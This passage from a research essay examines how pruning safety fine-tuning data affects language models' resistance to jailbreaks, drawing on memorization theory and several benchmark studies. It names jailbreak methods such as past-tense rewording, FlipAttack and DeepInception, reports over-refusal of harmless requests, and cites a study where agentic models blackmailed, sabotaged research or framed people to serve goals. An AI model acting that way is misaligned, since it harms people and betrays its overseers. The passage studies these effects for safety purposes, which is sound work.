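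In this model, deleting a lone example is at least as bad as failing to fit it. A pruning rule, like the learning algorithm, may be unable to distinguish a correct refusal of a strange new attack from a preference pair with a wrong label, because both may look like exceptions to the rest of the dataset. The label cleaning that Yeh and Li recommend could therefore remove some of the examples that protect a model in unusual situations.

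Testing the argument requires a measure of how much a model depends on one example. Feldman defines memorization as

$$\operatorname{mem}(i)=\Pr_{h\sim A(S)}[h(x_i)=y_i]-\Pr_{h\sim A(S^{\setminus i})}[h(x_i)=y_i]$$

Here $A$ is the training algorithm, $S$ is the dataset, $S^{\setminus i}$ is the dataset without example $i$, and $h$ is the resulting model. Memorization is high if the model gets example $i$ right only when it has trained on that example. Influence is the same difference measured on a test example instead of on example $i$.

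Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, estimated both quantities for CIFAR-100, a set of 50,000 training photographs in 100 classes. They trained 4,000 networks, each on a random 70% of these images. For each pair of a training image and a test image, they compared the networks trained with that training image to those trained without it. They found a strong influence in 1,015 pairs. These pairs involved 888 test images, 774 of which depended strongly on just one training image.

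Removing every training image in those pairs, about 2% of the dataset at most, lowered accuracy on the whole test set from 76.06% to 73.52%. Accuracy on the 888 dependent test images fell from 72.14% to 45.38%, which accounts for nearly all of the overall loss. Pruning that kept about 98% of the data therefore still caused a large local failure, with only a small change in average accuracy.

Some fall in accuracy was inevitable because Feldman and Zhang chose those test images for their dependence on particular training images. The most strongly linked pairs of training and test images were also mostly near-duplicates or photographs from the same session, so they involve only a narrow kind of generalization. But more than 80% of the pairs had weaker links, and those usually showed similar objects in separate photographs.

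*Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) also links memorising rare examples to better handling of new combinations of their features. Many jailbreaks combine known tricks, so if this carries over to alignment data, removing the only example of one trick would weaken a model against every attack that uses it.

### How pruning methods score examples

Published pruning methods don't set out to discard rare examples. GraNd, EL2N and forgetting scores are three well-known difficulty scores from image classification, and all of them favour the examples that a network finds hard. (Dataset cartography, which tracks a model's confidence in each example during training, belongs to the same family.)

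Paul and colleagues define the GraNd score of an example as the average length of its loss gradient early in training:

$$\text{GraNd}(x,y)=\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\nabla_\theta\,\ell(x,y)\rVert_2$$

An example's score is the length of its loss gradient, averaged over networks that start from different random weights. Removing an example from one training step provably changes how fast the loss falls on any other example by at most a constant times the length of the removed example's gradient. An example with a low score therefore has little effect on the rest of the dataset at that step. A high score doesn't guarantee a large effect, because large gradients can cancel each other out.

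EL2N is a cheaper approximation. It compares the predicted probabilities $\hat p(x)$ with the correct answer $y$, written as a list with 1 for the right class and 0 for the others:

$$\text{EL2N}(x,y)=\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \hat p(x)-y\rVert_2$$

Suppose there are three classes and the first is correct. A network that gives them probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 has an error of 0.12, while one that gives 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1 has an error of 1.07. To prune with EL2N, Paul and colleagues train ten networks for a few passes over the data, average each example's error across the networks and discard the examples with the lowest averages. They then train a new network from scratch on the rest.

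With this method they could discard half of CIFAR-10, a similar dataset with 10 classes, without losing accuracy. Accuracy dropped sharply under extreme pruning. They suspect that the highest-scoring examples cover the data so badly that the pruned dataset can lack an entire large subpopulation.

Forgetting scores use the whole course of training. In *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*, Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018) count how often the network gets each training example wrong after getting it right the previous time it came up. Examples that the network never learns go to the top of the ranking, and pruning starts with those it has never forgotten. On CIFAR-10, 31.3% of the training examples were not forgotten in any of five runs. When Toneva and colleagues changed 20% of the labels at random, the most forgotten examples were those with wrong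 labels, so a high count can indicate either an unusual example or a wrong label.

The fourth method, k-center selection, aims for coverage instead of difficulty. Sener and Savarese (2017), in *Active Learning for Convolutional Neural Networks*, represent each image by the activations in one of a network's last layers and start from a small random set. They repeatedly add the image farthest from its nearest selected neighbour until the set is large enough. The largest distance that remains between any image and its nearest selected neighbour is called the covering radius, and this greedy procedure keeps it within a factor of two of the smallest possible. They prove that a smaller radius lowers the upper bound on the average loss over the full dataset, if the network fits the selected examples perfectly and its loss changes smoothly from one image to the next.

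That guarantee is again about an average, although k-center seems the most likely of the four to keep rare examples, because it selects isolated points next. Sener and Savarese treat this as a weakness and prefer a robust version that may leave up to one point in 10,000 uncovered. Coverage also depends on the representation. If two prompts about the same crime have similar representations but only one is a jailbreak, k-center may keep just one of them.

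### What pruning did to the worst classes

In *DRoP*, Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe (2024) tested all four methods and random pruning, measuring the trained networks' average and worst-class accuracy. Networks trained on all of the data had an average accuracy of 70.0% on CIFAR-100 and 35.8% on its worst class. On TinyImageNet, a harder dataset, the figures were 61.6% and 17.8%. The table gives average accuracy and then worst-class accuracy at three keep ratios. Its last row uses class quotas, a remedy explained below.

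| Method | CIFAR-100, 80% kept | CIFAR-100, 50% | CIFAR-100, 30% | TinyImageNet, 80% | TinyImageNet, 50% | TinyImageNet, 30% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 68.2 / 33.0 | 64.8 / 30.1 | 59.1 / 24.7 | 59.7 / 17.3 | 53.6 / 10.0 | 47.8 / 8.7 |
| GraNd | 69.3 / 39.0 | 58.5 / 31.7 | 40.4 / 12.3 | 60.0 / 15.8 | 48.7 / 12.4 | 30.4 / 1.0 |
| Forgetting | 69.4 / 33.3 | 65.2 / 34.0 | 56.1 / 26.3 | 60.2 / 15.2 | 48.1 / 9.5 | 25.9 / 1.0 |
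| Random with quotas | 68.0 / 40.3 | 63.7 / 45.3 | 57.2 / 34.3 | 58.1 / 16.9 | 51.3 / 20.0 | 45.8 / 16.2 |

Vysogorets and colleagues conclude that existing methods often widen the gap between classes and that a strong average can hide this. The table supports the first claim better than the second. Pruning half of TinyImageNet by forgetting score lowered the average by about a fifth and the worst class by nearly half, in relative terms, but a developer would have noticed the fall in the average. With 80% kept, the worst class sometimes improved, as it did with GraNd on CIFAR-100. Differences of two or three points in the worst class mean little, because each class had only a few dozen test images.

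The clearest hidden failure came from a fifth method, Dynamic Uncertainty, which keeps the examples whose predicted probability of the correct label varies most during training. In two of the experiments, one on CIFAR-100 and one on ImageNet, it had arguably the best average accuracy of any method but did very badly on the worst classes. When it kept 10% of CIFAR-100, it removed some classes entirely. Each class makes up 1% of the test set, so complete failure on one lowers average accuracy by at most one percentage point.

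The remedy sets a quota for each class and then prunes at random within it. If $a_k$ is the accuracy on class $k$ of a preliminary network trained on all the data, the share of the class to keep is

$$d_k=\frac{d\,(1-a_k)}{Z}$$

Here $d$ is the overall keep ratio and $Z$ is a constant that makes the total amount kept match $d$. For two classes of equal size with accuracies of 90% and 60%, and an overall keep ratio of 50%, the method keeps 20% of the easier class and 80% of the harder one. When half of CIFAR-100 was kept, these quotas raised worst-class accuracy to 45.3%, almost 10 points higher than training on the full dataset, but lowered average accuracy by about 6 points.

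Vysogorets and colleagues use a toy model to explain why random selection within a class can beat a careful choice. The model has two classes on a line, one narrow and one wide, separated by a threshold. With equal amounts of data, the threshold with the fewest errors misclassifies 4.8% of the narrow class and 12.1% of the wide one. Discarding the most typical examples of each class leaves the best threshold where it was, because all the examples near the boundary remain. Thinning the narrow class at random removes some of its examples near the boundary too, so the threshold moves. With the right proportions, both classes have an error of 9.1%.

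Random pruning was a strong method even without quotas. With 30% of the data kept, it had a better average than GraNd or forgetting scores on both datasets in the table, though not on the easier CIFAR-10. A random subset keeps every group in roughly its original proportion, which works well unless the group is too small for the subset. A random subset of 1,000 examples will almost certainly include some from a group with a 1% share, but has about a 37% chance of including none from a group with a 0.1% share.

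Quotas are harder to apply to alignment data because they require a label and a measured error rate for each group, and developers have neither for a type of attack that nobody has thought of.

### Evidence from safety training

The closest equivalent in language models is a 2024 experiment in *WILDTEAMING at Scale* on the four parts of WildJailbreak: 50,050 plain harmful prompts, 50,050 plain harmless ones, 82,728 adversarial harmful ones and 78,706 adversarial harmless ones. GPT-4 wrote the plain prompts and GPT-3.5 wrote the responses. Each adversarial harmful prompt has the same refusal as the plain prompt it is based on.

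GPT-4 found 105,438 uses of tactics in the 16,854 user prompts that supplied the tactics for these jailbreaks, and clustering grouped them into 5,688 distinct tactics. Many of these tactics seem to be rare. A subset of 1,000 jailbreaks with two to seven tactics each could contain at most 7,000 uses, and common tactics would probably account for many of those.

To find out what each part contributes, the researchers fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on about 300,000 general examples without refusals, plus 50,000 examples from each chosen part. The first three columns show attack success rates, and the last shows the refusal rate on harmless prompts that resemble jailbreaks, all in per cent. DAN, short for "Do Anything Now", is a set of human-written jailbreak templates.

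| Safety data added | Plain prompts (HarmBench) | Jailbreaks (WildJailbreak test) | Jailbreaks (DAN) | Harmless lookalikes refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 59.1 | 71.0 | 66.0 | 0.8 |
| All four parts | 3.1 | 1.7 | 14.0 | 1.6 |
| Plain, harmful and harmless | 1.9 | 57.5 | 43.7 | 1.2 |
| Adversarial, harmful and harmless | 20.8 | 2.5 | 16.0 | 2.8 |
| Adversarial, harmful only | 32.1 | 1.0 | 44.3 | 54.8 |

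Training only on plain prompts gave the best result on plain prompts but helped little against WildJailbreak's adversarial ones. A developer who tested the model on HarmBench alone would have concluded that dropping the adversarial prompts was harmless. Training only on adversarial prompts carried over better, cutting the success rate of plain requests from 59.1% to 20.8%, compared with 3.1% after training on all four parts.

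Size probably doesn't explain the result, although the two-part sets were half the size of the full mixture and the comparison has no mixed set of the same size. The plain set did better than the full one on plain prompts, and in a separate experiment just 2,000 mixed safety examples made the model much safer.

The last row is the most worrying one for pruning. Removing the harmless adversarial prompts lowered the attack success rate on WildJailbreak from 2.5% to 1.0% but raised it on DAN from 16.0% to 44.3%. It isn't obvious why harmless examples would help a model resist attacks. Without them, the model may have learned to refuse anything in the style of WildJailbreak's jailbreaks, which would work on the WildJailbreak test but not on templates from elsewhere. The 54.8% refusal rate on harmless lookalikes fits this explanation, as does Chang and colleagues' finding that training on WildJailbreak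 did not make models safer across several kinds of jailbreak.

A much smaller shift can also defeat refusal training. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, found that several leading models of the time refused nearly all of a set of harmful requests but answered many of them when they were reworded in the past tense. The researchers then fine-tuned one of the models on a few hundred past-tense requests with refusals, mixed with ordinary conversations. With enough refusals, the rewording almost stopped working, even for requests not in the training data. Over-refusal also rose, from 3% to 22% when refusals made up 5% of the mix and to 61% when they made up 30%.

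This result fits the case for small sets, since a few hundred examples were enough, but they had to be the right ones. A pruning rule that keeps one example per topic could easily discard all of them, because each has a present-tense equivalent on the same topic.

Neither study used an actual pruning method. Both compared including a whole type of example with leaving it out entirely. Most pruning rules would leave a few examples of each type, so the results probably overstate the effect of ordinary pruning.

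### Whether the image results carry over

This case is weakest where it extends results from image classifiers to language models. Feldman assumes that a model can't do well on a subpopulation until it has trained on an example from it. That is plausible for networks that start from random weights, like those Feldman and Zhang used, but pretraining may have already exposed a language model to most subpopulations in some form.

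There are also few direct tests of the long-tail argument on language. The first, *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP*, appeared only in 2022. A survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), says that it is unclear whether the theoretical results extend to more typical datasets, and that memorization can hurt when many labels are wrong.

One of Feldman and Zhang's own experiments gives some support to people who trust pretraining. Feldman and Zhang took a network trained on all of CIFAR-100, froze every layer except the last, and retrained that layer on random 70% subsets. Only 38 training images had a high memorization score, compared with 18,099 when they retrained the whole network. Accuracy was 75.8%, almost the same as with all of the data. Once a network has a good internal representation, discarding examples seems to lower accuracy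 very little. If the superficial alignment hypothesis is right, and alignment only selects among behaviours that pretraining has already supplied, then pruning alignment data is more like retraining the last layer than like training from scratch.

The comparison is imperfect because the frozen layers had already learned from the images that the subsets left out. Pretraining can make up for omitted examples in this way only when an attack resembles something in the pretraining text. It probably does for a request inside a short story, but perhaps not for a newly invented encoding.

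A second reason to expect language models to do better is that most harmful prompts in safety training call for the same behaviour, and refusals of one kind of request can teach a model to refuse another. Andriushchenko and Flammarion point out that refusals carry over to other languages and to many rewordings absent from the training data. In CIFAR-100, by contrast, each class has its own label, so if pruning removes every picture of a class, the network cannot learn when to use that label.

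A pretrained model can still do poorly on some groups of examples. Sagawa and colleagues also fine-tuned BERT, an early pretrained language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the training data, words like "never" usually appeared in contradictions. The model was right 82.5% of the time on average and 65.7% of the time in its worst group. This is weak evidence about a large model trained on a pruned safety set, because BERT is much smaller than current models and nobody had pruned its data.

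The WildJailbreak experiment is stronger evidence, since Llama 2 had been fully pretrained and still complied with 57.5% of the jailbreaks after training on plain refusals. One plausible explanation is that the model could already interpret those requests and needed only a few adversarial examples to learn to refuse them. If so, the safety of a pruned dataset depends on whether pruning keeps those few examples.

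## Whether pruned models lose more on adversarial prompts than on plain ones

The two views on pruning make the same prediction for plain harmful prompts, which a model can learn to refuse from few examples. A pruned model should lose more on jailbreaks than on plain prompts if the case against pruning is right, and about the same on both if the case for small sets is right. The most direct comparison, across six pairs of dataset and model, gave mixed results. In one pair, the pruned model lost 18 points on a set of jailbreaks and almost none on the matching plain prompts. In most of the others, the two losses were nearly equal.

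### Measuring the extra loss

The comparison needs four unsafe rates. Let $u_D$ be the unsafe rate of a model trained on the full dataset and $u_S$ the rate of the same model trained on a subset, each measured on adversarial and on plain prompts. The excess adversarial loss, in percentage points, is

$$E=\bigl(u_S^{\text{adv}}-u_D^{\text{adv}}\bigr)-\bigl(u_S^{\text{plain}}-u_D^{\text{plain}}\bigr)$$

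and the same comparison as a ratio is

$$R=\frac{u_S^{\text{adv}}/u_D^{\text{adv}}}{u_S^{\text{plain}}/u_D^{\text{plain}}}$$

Pruning does more harm on adversarial prompts than on plain ones if $E$ is above 0 or $R$ is above 1, but the two measures can disagree. Suppose the full-data model fails on 2% of plain prompts and 20% of jailbreaks, and the pruned model fails on 3% and 30%. The failure rate rises by 1 point on plain prompts and 10 points on jailbreaks, so $E$ is 9 points, which suggests a particular weakness to jailbreaks. $R$ is 1 because both rates rose by half, and a test on plain prompts would have revealed the same proportional increase.

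Critics of pruning worry about a hidden failure in which jailbreak failures multiply while the plain rate hardly changes, which requires $R$ well above 1. But $R$ is erratic when the rates are close to zero, because going from one unsafe response to two doubles the rate, so it makes sense to look at both numbers.

### Random subsets against full datasets

Li and colleagues developed a method that selects prompts by the internal features they activate. As a control, they drew 2,400 examples at random from each of three public safety datasets: WildJailbreak (about 0.9% of 262,000 examples), TRIDENT-Core (about 9% of 26,000) and TRIDENT-Edge (about 13% of 19,000). They then fine-tuned the same starting models on each random subset and each full dataset, with the same hyperparameters.

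The starting models were Qwen3.5-9B-Base and the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, which was first fine-tuned on general instructions without any safety data. Two of the benchmarks, SALAD-Bench and S-Eval, have separate sets of plain and jailbreak prompts. Each cell gives the unsafe rate in per cent, first for the full dataset and then for the random subset.

| Dataset and model | SALAD-Bench, plain | SALAD-Bench, jailbreak | S-Eval, plain | S-Eval, jailbreak |
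| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WildJailbreak, Llama | 5.66 → 5.90 | 14.86 → 33.14 | 14.32 → 19.75 | 23.34 → 32.11 |
| WildJailbreak, Qwen | 5.40 → 3.42 | 12.26 → 10.72 | 12.57 → 17.13 | 24.81 → 27.56 |
| TRIDENT-Edge, Llama | 1.17 → 1.36 | 1.16 → 1.36 | 1.54 → 1.82 | 7.25 → 8.14 |
| TRIDENT-Edge, Qwen | 1.67 → 1.82 | 2.26 → 6.84 | 2.54 → 3.91 | 8.84 → 13.36 |
| TRIDENT-Core, Llama | 1.14 → 1.74 | 2.16 → 2.50 | 2.15 → 3.30 | 8.33 → 9.96 |
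| TRIDENT-Core, Qwen | 1.93 → 2.21 | 3.56 → 3.92 | 4.19 → 4.25 | 11.80 → 11.60 |

Li and colleagues made this comparison to show that their own dataset beats others of the same size, and they don't calculate the excess loss. It follows from their rates:

| Dataset and model | SALAD-Bench, $E$ | SALAD-Bench, $R$ | S-Eval, $E$ | S-Eval, $R$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WildJailbreak, Llama | +18.04 | 2.14 | +3.34 | 1.00 |
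| WildJailbreak, Qwen | +0.44 | 1.38 | −1.81 | 0.82 |
| TRIDENT-Edge, Llama | +0.01 | 1.01 | +0.61 | 0.95 |
| TRIDENT-Edge, Qwen | +4.43 | 2.78 | +3.15 | 0.98 |
| TRIDENT-Core, Llama | −0.26 | 0.76 | +0.48 | 0.78 |
| TRIDENT-Core, Qwen | +0.08 | 0.96 | −0.26 | 0.97 |

On SALAD-Bench, pruning raised failures much more on jailbreaks than on plain prompts in two of the six pairs. Pruning WildJailbreak more than doubled the Llama model's failures on jailbreaks, while its failure rate on plain prompts rose by a quarter of a percentage point. A developer who tested only those plain prompts would have concluded that 1% of the dataset was as good as all of it. Pruning TRIDENT-Edge tripled the Qwen model's failures on jailbreaks, with hardly any change on plain prompts. In the other four pairs, $E$ is less than half a percentage point in either direction.

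On S-Eval, the same two pairs have the largest $E$, at about 3 points each, but $R$ is close to 1 in both because failures on plain prompts rose in the same proportion. $R$ is not clearly above 1 in any of the six pairs. Pruning therefore did damage on S-Eval too, but a test with plain prompts would have detected it.

This difference between the benchmarks suggests that plain prompts vary a good deal in difficulty. After training on all of WildJailbreak, the Llama model failed on 14.3% of S-Eval's plain prompts and 5.7% of SALAD-Bench's, though each benchmark has its own automatic judge, which may account for some of the gap. An easier plain test is more likely to miss a loss from pruning.

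Li and colleagues also used a third set of jailbreaks, Jailbreak-Distillation, which has no plain counterpart. Pruning raised the unsafe rate on this set from 4.5% to 13.6% for Llama with WildJailbreak, and from 0.7% to 3.9% for Qwen with TRIDENT-Edge. After pruning, these two models were less safe on all three jailbreak sets. But all three sets tested the same trained models, so the results don't show whether another random subset or training run would give the same result.

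Chang and colleagues give some idea of how much a rerun can change the results. They trained 150 small models and attributed 49% of the variation in how often jailbreaks worked to the pretraining data, 32% to the particular pretraining run, and 19% to the order of the examples in safety training. With one run per cell, a value of $E$ below about one point means very little, and the 4.4 points for Qwen need to be checked with a repeat run. An 18-point gap is unlikely to be due to the order of the examples.

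### Why the pairs differ

The keep ratio alone doesn't explain why only some pruned models lost protection. Li and colleagues kept less than 1% of WildJailbreak and around a tenth of each TRIDENT dataset, but Qwen got slightly safer on both halves of SALAD-Bench with the same share of WildJailbreak. Training steps can't explain it either, because the full-data model took far more of them in every pair.

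The composition of the datasets probably matters more. According to the counts in *WILDTEAMING at Scale*, about 49% of the prompts in WildJailbreak are harmless. A random sample of 2,400 would contain roughly 460 plain harmful prompts, 460 plain harmless ones, 760 jailbreaks and 720 harmless prompts written in the style of jailbreaks. The jailbreaks and their harmless counterparts look alike but call for opposite responses, so the model has to learn to tell them apart by content. TRIDENT contains only harmful prompts, so a model can fit it by learning to refuse nearly everything that sounds suspicious, which is easier and should take fewer examples.

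The refusal rates on harmless prompts fit this explanation for Llama. Averaged over five benchmarks of harmless requests, the model trained on the WildJailbreak subset refused 37% and the model trained on the full dataset refused 29%. Training on the full dataset made the model better at stopping jailbreaks and more willing to answer harmless requests, so it seems to have improved the model's ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. *WILDTEAMING at Scale* reports a similar result from an earlier experiment with Llama 2. Although 2,000 WildJailbreak examples made that model much safer, it needed up to 60,000 to score above 95% on an average of safe responses to harmful prompts and answers to harmless ones.

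Indiscriminate refusal may also explain why the Llama model lost so little when Li and colleagues pruned TRIDENT-Edge. It refused 52% of the harmless requests after training on the random subset. A model that refuses this often will stop most jailbreaks whether or not it can distinguish them from harmless requests, so a larger dataset can add little protection. Qwen refused 35% after training on the subset and 40% after training on the full dataset. Some of the protection Qwen lost to pruning may therefore have come from a general tendency to refuse, though a 5-point drop in refusals seems small beside a threefold rise in jailbreak failures.

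None of this explains why Qwen handled the WildJailbreak subset when Llama did not. Newer base models' pretraining data may include more refusals and more discussion of jailbreaks, but that should have helped Qwen with TRIDENT-Edge too. It may be hard to predict which gaps a given model will have. When Chang and colleagues gave the same safety training to two copies of one pretrained model, the copies' failure rates on individual jailbreaks correlated at 0.984. For two models pretrained on the same data from different random seeds, the correlation fell to 0.811. Llama and Qwen differ in far more than their seeds, so the examples one needs may be redundant for the other.

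A dataset size chosen by testing one model on familiar prompts may be too small for another model facing adversarial ones. Li and colleagues settled on 1,200 safety examples after tests with Llama, whose unsafe rate on held-out prompts from TRIDENT-Edge fell from 2.75% with 600 examples to 0.85% with 1,200, but only to 0.70% with 1,800. That was a reasonable place to stop for Llama, since even the full TRIDENT-Edge dataset barely improved on a random 2,400 examples. For Qwen, however, the full dataset cut failures on SALAD-Bench's jailbreaks by two thirds compared with the random subset.

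### Cliff-as-a-Judge: 700 examples out of 40,000

Careful selection might avoid the losses that a random subset causes. The most striking claim of this kind comes from Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, who study reasoning models. They trained a probe, a very small classifier that reads the model's internal state at a single token and estimates the probability that the model will refuse:

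$$P(\text{refusal}\mid h_j)=\sigma(W^\top h_j+b)$$

Here $h_j$ is the internal state at token $j$, and $W$ and $b$ are the probe's fitted weights. The probe needed only 256 training examples to classify more than 95% of held-out cases correctly. Yin and colleagues applied it to every token in a model's chain of thought. In poorly aligned models, the refusal score climbed as the model worked through a harmful request and stayed high for most of the chain. The score then dropped sharply over the last few tokens, which form a fixed marker that closes the chain of thought. Yin and colleagues call this drop the refusal cliff.

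Their selection method, Cliff-as-a-Judge, ranks training examples by the size of the drop:

$$\text{MS}=I-I'$$

$I$ is the highest refusal score during the chain of thought, $I'$ is the score at the end, and MS stands for misalignment score. A prompt whose refusal score peaks at 0.9 and ends at 0.2 has an MS of 0.7. A prompt that the model already refuses might peak at 0.9 and end at 0.85, giving an MS of 0.05, so the method discards it.

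But a well-disguised jailbreak, whose harm the model never notices, might go from 0.2 to 0.1. It would then score only 0.1, and the method would discard it too, although the model has a lot to learn from it. This may not matter often, because Mao and colleagues found that reasoning models had identified the harm in nearly 80% of their unsafe responses to WildJailbreak. The method would tend to neglect the rest.

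Yin and colleagues fine-tuned two reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on the 700 highest-scoring examples of about 40,000 from WildJailbreak's training set. They compared the results with those from fine-tuning on all 40,000 or so and on two larger subsets, one selected by keyword rules and the other by a language model judge. JailbreakBench, despite its name, supplies the plain harmful requests, and the WildJailbreak test supplies the adversarial ones. The figures are attack success rates in per cent.

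| Training set | JailbreakBench, 8B | JailbreakBench, 7B | WildJailbreak, 8B | WildJailbreak, 7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 32.0 | 31.2 | 19.0 | 38.0 |
| All 40,000 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Keyword rules, 21,600 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 5.2 | 2.4 |
| Language-model judge, 5,600 | 4.0 | 1.5 | 6.5 | 1.8 |
| Cliff-as-a-Judge, 700 | 5.0 | 3.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |

For the 700 examples, $E$ is 1.5 points on the 8B model and 3 points on the 7B model, and $R$ is 1.5 and 2 respectively. The two larger subsets show the same pattern on the 8B model, where $E$ is 4.7 and 3 points, but on the 7B model they lost about equally on both kinds of prompt. Every subset did worse than the full data on adversarial prompts, but the keyword subset beat the full data on plain prompts on the 8B model. Overall, these results lean towards a modest extra loss on adversarial prompts.

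The plain figures are shaky. JailbreakBench has 100 harmful prompts, so a rise from 1% to 3% amounts to about two of them.

Yin and colleagues did not train on a random 700 examples. Li and colleagues' results show that a random subset of about 1% can do very well or very badly, depending on the model, so the 700 selected examples may be much better than a random 700 or no better at all. Comparing them with the larger subsets doesn't show which, because those subsets differ in both size and selection rule. On adversarial prompts, the judge's 5,600 examples did slightly worse than the 700 with the 8B model, but much better with the 7B model.

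As with STAR-1, the adversarial test shares a source with the training examples. On attacks from other sources, the full-data models might do worse, and the gap between them and the pruned models could be smaller or larger. The experiment still shows that a model can lose protection even against the kind of attack it was trained on.

### When "comparable" means six times as many failures

Yin and colleagues describe the safety of their 700-example models as "comparable" to that of models trained on everything. The word is defensible if safety means progress from the starting point. One way to express this is the share of the full dataset's improvement that the subset achieves:

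$$\text{recovered share}=\frac{u_0-u_S}{u_0-u_D}$$

where $u_0$ is the unsafe rate before safety training. On WildJailbreak, the 7B model went from 38% to 6% with the subset and from 38% to 1% with the full data, so it recovered 32 of 37 points, or 86%. The 8B model recovered 76%. On plain prompts both models recovered more than 90%.

Pruning looks more harmful when failures are counted. Out of 10,000 jailbreak attempts, the full-data 7B model would give about 100 unsafe responses and the pruned one about 600. The 8B model's failures triple, from 200 to 600. Attackers can also try again. If each attempt succeeds independently with a probability of 1%, ten attempts have a 10% chance of at least one success, and at 6% the chance is 46%. Real attempts aren't independent, but the pruned model would still be more likely to fail at least once. For a developer who expects persistent attackers, the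 number of remaining failures is a better measure than the 86% of the improvement that the pruned model keeps.

Scores that combine several benchmarks can hide even more. Li and colleagues rank datasets by F1, which gives equal weight to safety and to answering harmless requests. On Qwen, their finished dataset of 2,400 examples has the best F1, 87.1, compared with 74.0 for all of TRIDENT-Edge. Yet the model trained on it gave unsafe responses to 8.0% of SALAD-Bench's jailbreaks and 26.2% of S-Eval's, against 2.3% and 8.8% for TRIDENT-Edge. Half of their dataset consists of harmless requests with answers, so the trade-off between safety and answering harmless requests is deliberate and involves more than pruning.

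Preference pairs raise the same issue. Zhang, Nian and colleagues (2026), in *DOG-DPO*, selected 30,000 of 259,000 safety-related pairs, a keep ratio of 11.6%, and trained models on them with DPO. They represent each pair by the difference between the model's internal states for the preferred and rejected responses:

$$z=h(x,y^+)-h(x,y^-)$$

The method then searches for a subset whose difference vectors are long and point in many directions, so that few pairs are redundant. The experiments include the two controls that matter most, random pairs and the full dataset, and the subset reportedly "recovers most of the safety gains" of full training.

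The main robustness score averages four benchmarks. AutoDAN and WildJailbreak consist of jailbreaks, while JailbreakBench and HarmBench consist mainly of plain requests. If pruning raised the unsafe rate by 10 points on both jailbreak benchmarks and left it unchanged on the other two, the robustness score would fall by 5 points. The overall score, which averages robustness with measures of general usefulness, would fall by only 2.5 points.

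The way the method weights outliers is a reason to check the jailbreak results separately. For directions specific to one source dataset, Zhang and colleagues multiply each example's contribution by roughly $\exp(-d^2/2)$ to avoid selecting noise, where $d$ measures how far the example is from what is typical of its dataset. The weight is 0.61 at a distance of 1 and 0.01 at a distance of 3. If Feldman's long-tail argument applies to alignment data, some of those outliers are the only examples of a rare kind of attack.

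### Larger models

The models so far have at most 9 billion parameters. There are few direct tests on larger ones, and the two most relevant results from 2026 are about slightly different questions.

*Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) includes Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model with 30 billion parameters that sends each token through only a few of its subnetworks, called experts. The paper's method retrains the experts that jailbreaks activate unusually strongly. In its experiments on dataset size, 25 to 50% of the available attack examples were enough. This suggests that the attack data can be pruned, but the result covers only attacks of the same types as those in training.

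In another experiment in the paper, the researchers left whole types of attack out of the training data. FlipAttack scrambles the order of the text in a request, DeepInception places the request inside nested fictional scenes, and Persuasion adds arguments for complying. The figures show what percentage of Qwen's responses were harmless when the requests had been held out of training.

| Attacks in training | FlipAttack | DeepInception | Persuasion |
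| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4 | 4 | 9 |
| FlipAttack only | 100 | 50 | 18 |
| DeepInception only | 2 | 100 | 19 |
| Persuasion only | 0 | 6 | 100 |
| All three | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Training this model on FlipAttack helped a good deal against DeepInception, but most of the other gains on attacks absent from training were small, and resistance to FlipAttack fell slightly after training on either of the other attacks. The paper's description of these improvements as consistent is therefore too generous for this model.

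New topics were much less of a problem than new attacks. A smaller model trained on all three attacks gave harmless responses to 87 to 99% of prompts that applied those attacks to a separate set of harmful requests. The method changes only 10 to 15% of the experts in each layer, so ordinary fine-tuning may generalise differently. Still, halving the examples of each attack seems far safer than halving the number of attacks.

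The second result, from Anthropic, concerns a different kind of failure. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested whether models acting as agents would blackmail people, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime when this served their assigned goals. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts of similar scenarios, filtered so that the assistant always behaved well, but this reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. Filtering by a preference model's score worked even worse. Training on better responses, in which the assistant reasoned about its values, cut the rate to about 3%, and increasing that dataset from roughly 30 million to 85 million tokens cut it to about 1%.

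They got the same result from just 3 million tokens of quite different data, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives thoughtful advice. The model trained on this data also did best on a broader assessment of misaligned behaviour. Training on scenarios like those in the test lowered the measured rate but didn't reduce misalignment in held-out assessments.

This is some of the best evidence that a small dataset can produce good behaviour far from its training prompts. It is weaker evidence for pruning, because Kutasov and colleagues wrote the advice dataset for the purpose instead of selecting it from the larger one. They also had the model revise every response against Anthropic's written principles for Claude, and misbehaviour rose to 19% without that revision.

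The experiment also didn't test jailbreaks, but the researchers think it makes sense to train directly against narrow problems such as susceptibility to a specific jailbreak. On that view, a developer could replace much of the data that teaches good conduct in general with a small set of principled examples, but would still want to keep the examples of known attacks.

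## Whether to keep or drop the difficult examples

Many pruning rules rank examples by difficulty and keep one end of the ranking. Which end they keep could matter a lot for safety, because jailbreaks paired with refusals are probably harder for a model to learn from than plain requests paired with refusals. Published advice conflicts. A well-known 2020 study of language classifiers found that training on difficult examples gave better results on unfamiliar test sets, while most recent studies of preference pairs recommend dropping them. The studies disagree partly because they define "difficult" differently.

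### Different measures of difficulty

| Measure | How researchers calculate it | What counts as difficult |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Confidence and variability | Mean and spread of the probability of the correct label during training | A low mean or a wide spread |
| Validation loss | DPO loss on a preference pair, from a model that did not train on it | A high loss |
| Implicit reward gap | DPO margin between the preferred and rejected responses, from a model that is already aligned | A small or negative gap |
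| External reward gap | Difference between a reward model's scores for the two responses | A small gap |
| Mean reward of a prompt | Average score of several responses that the model itself writes | A low average |

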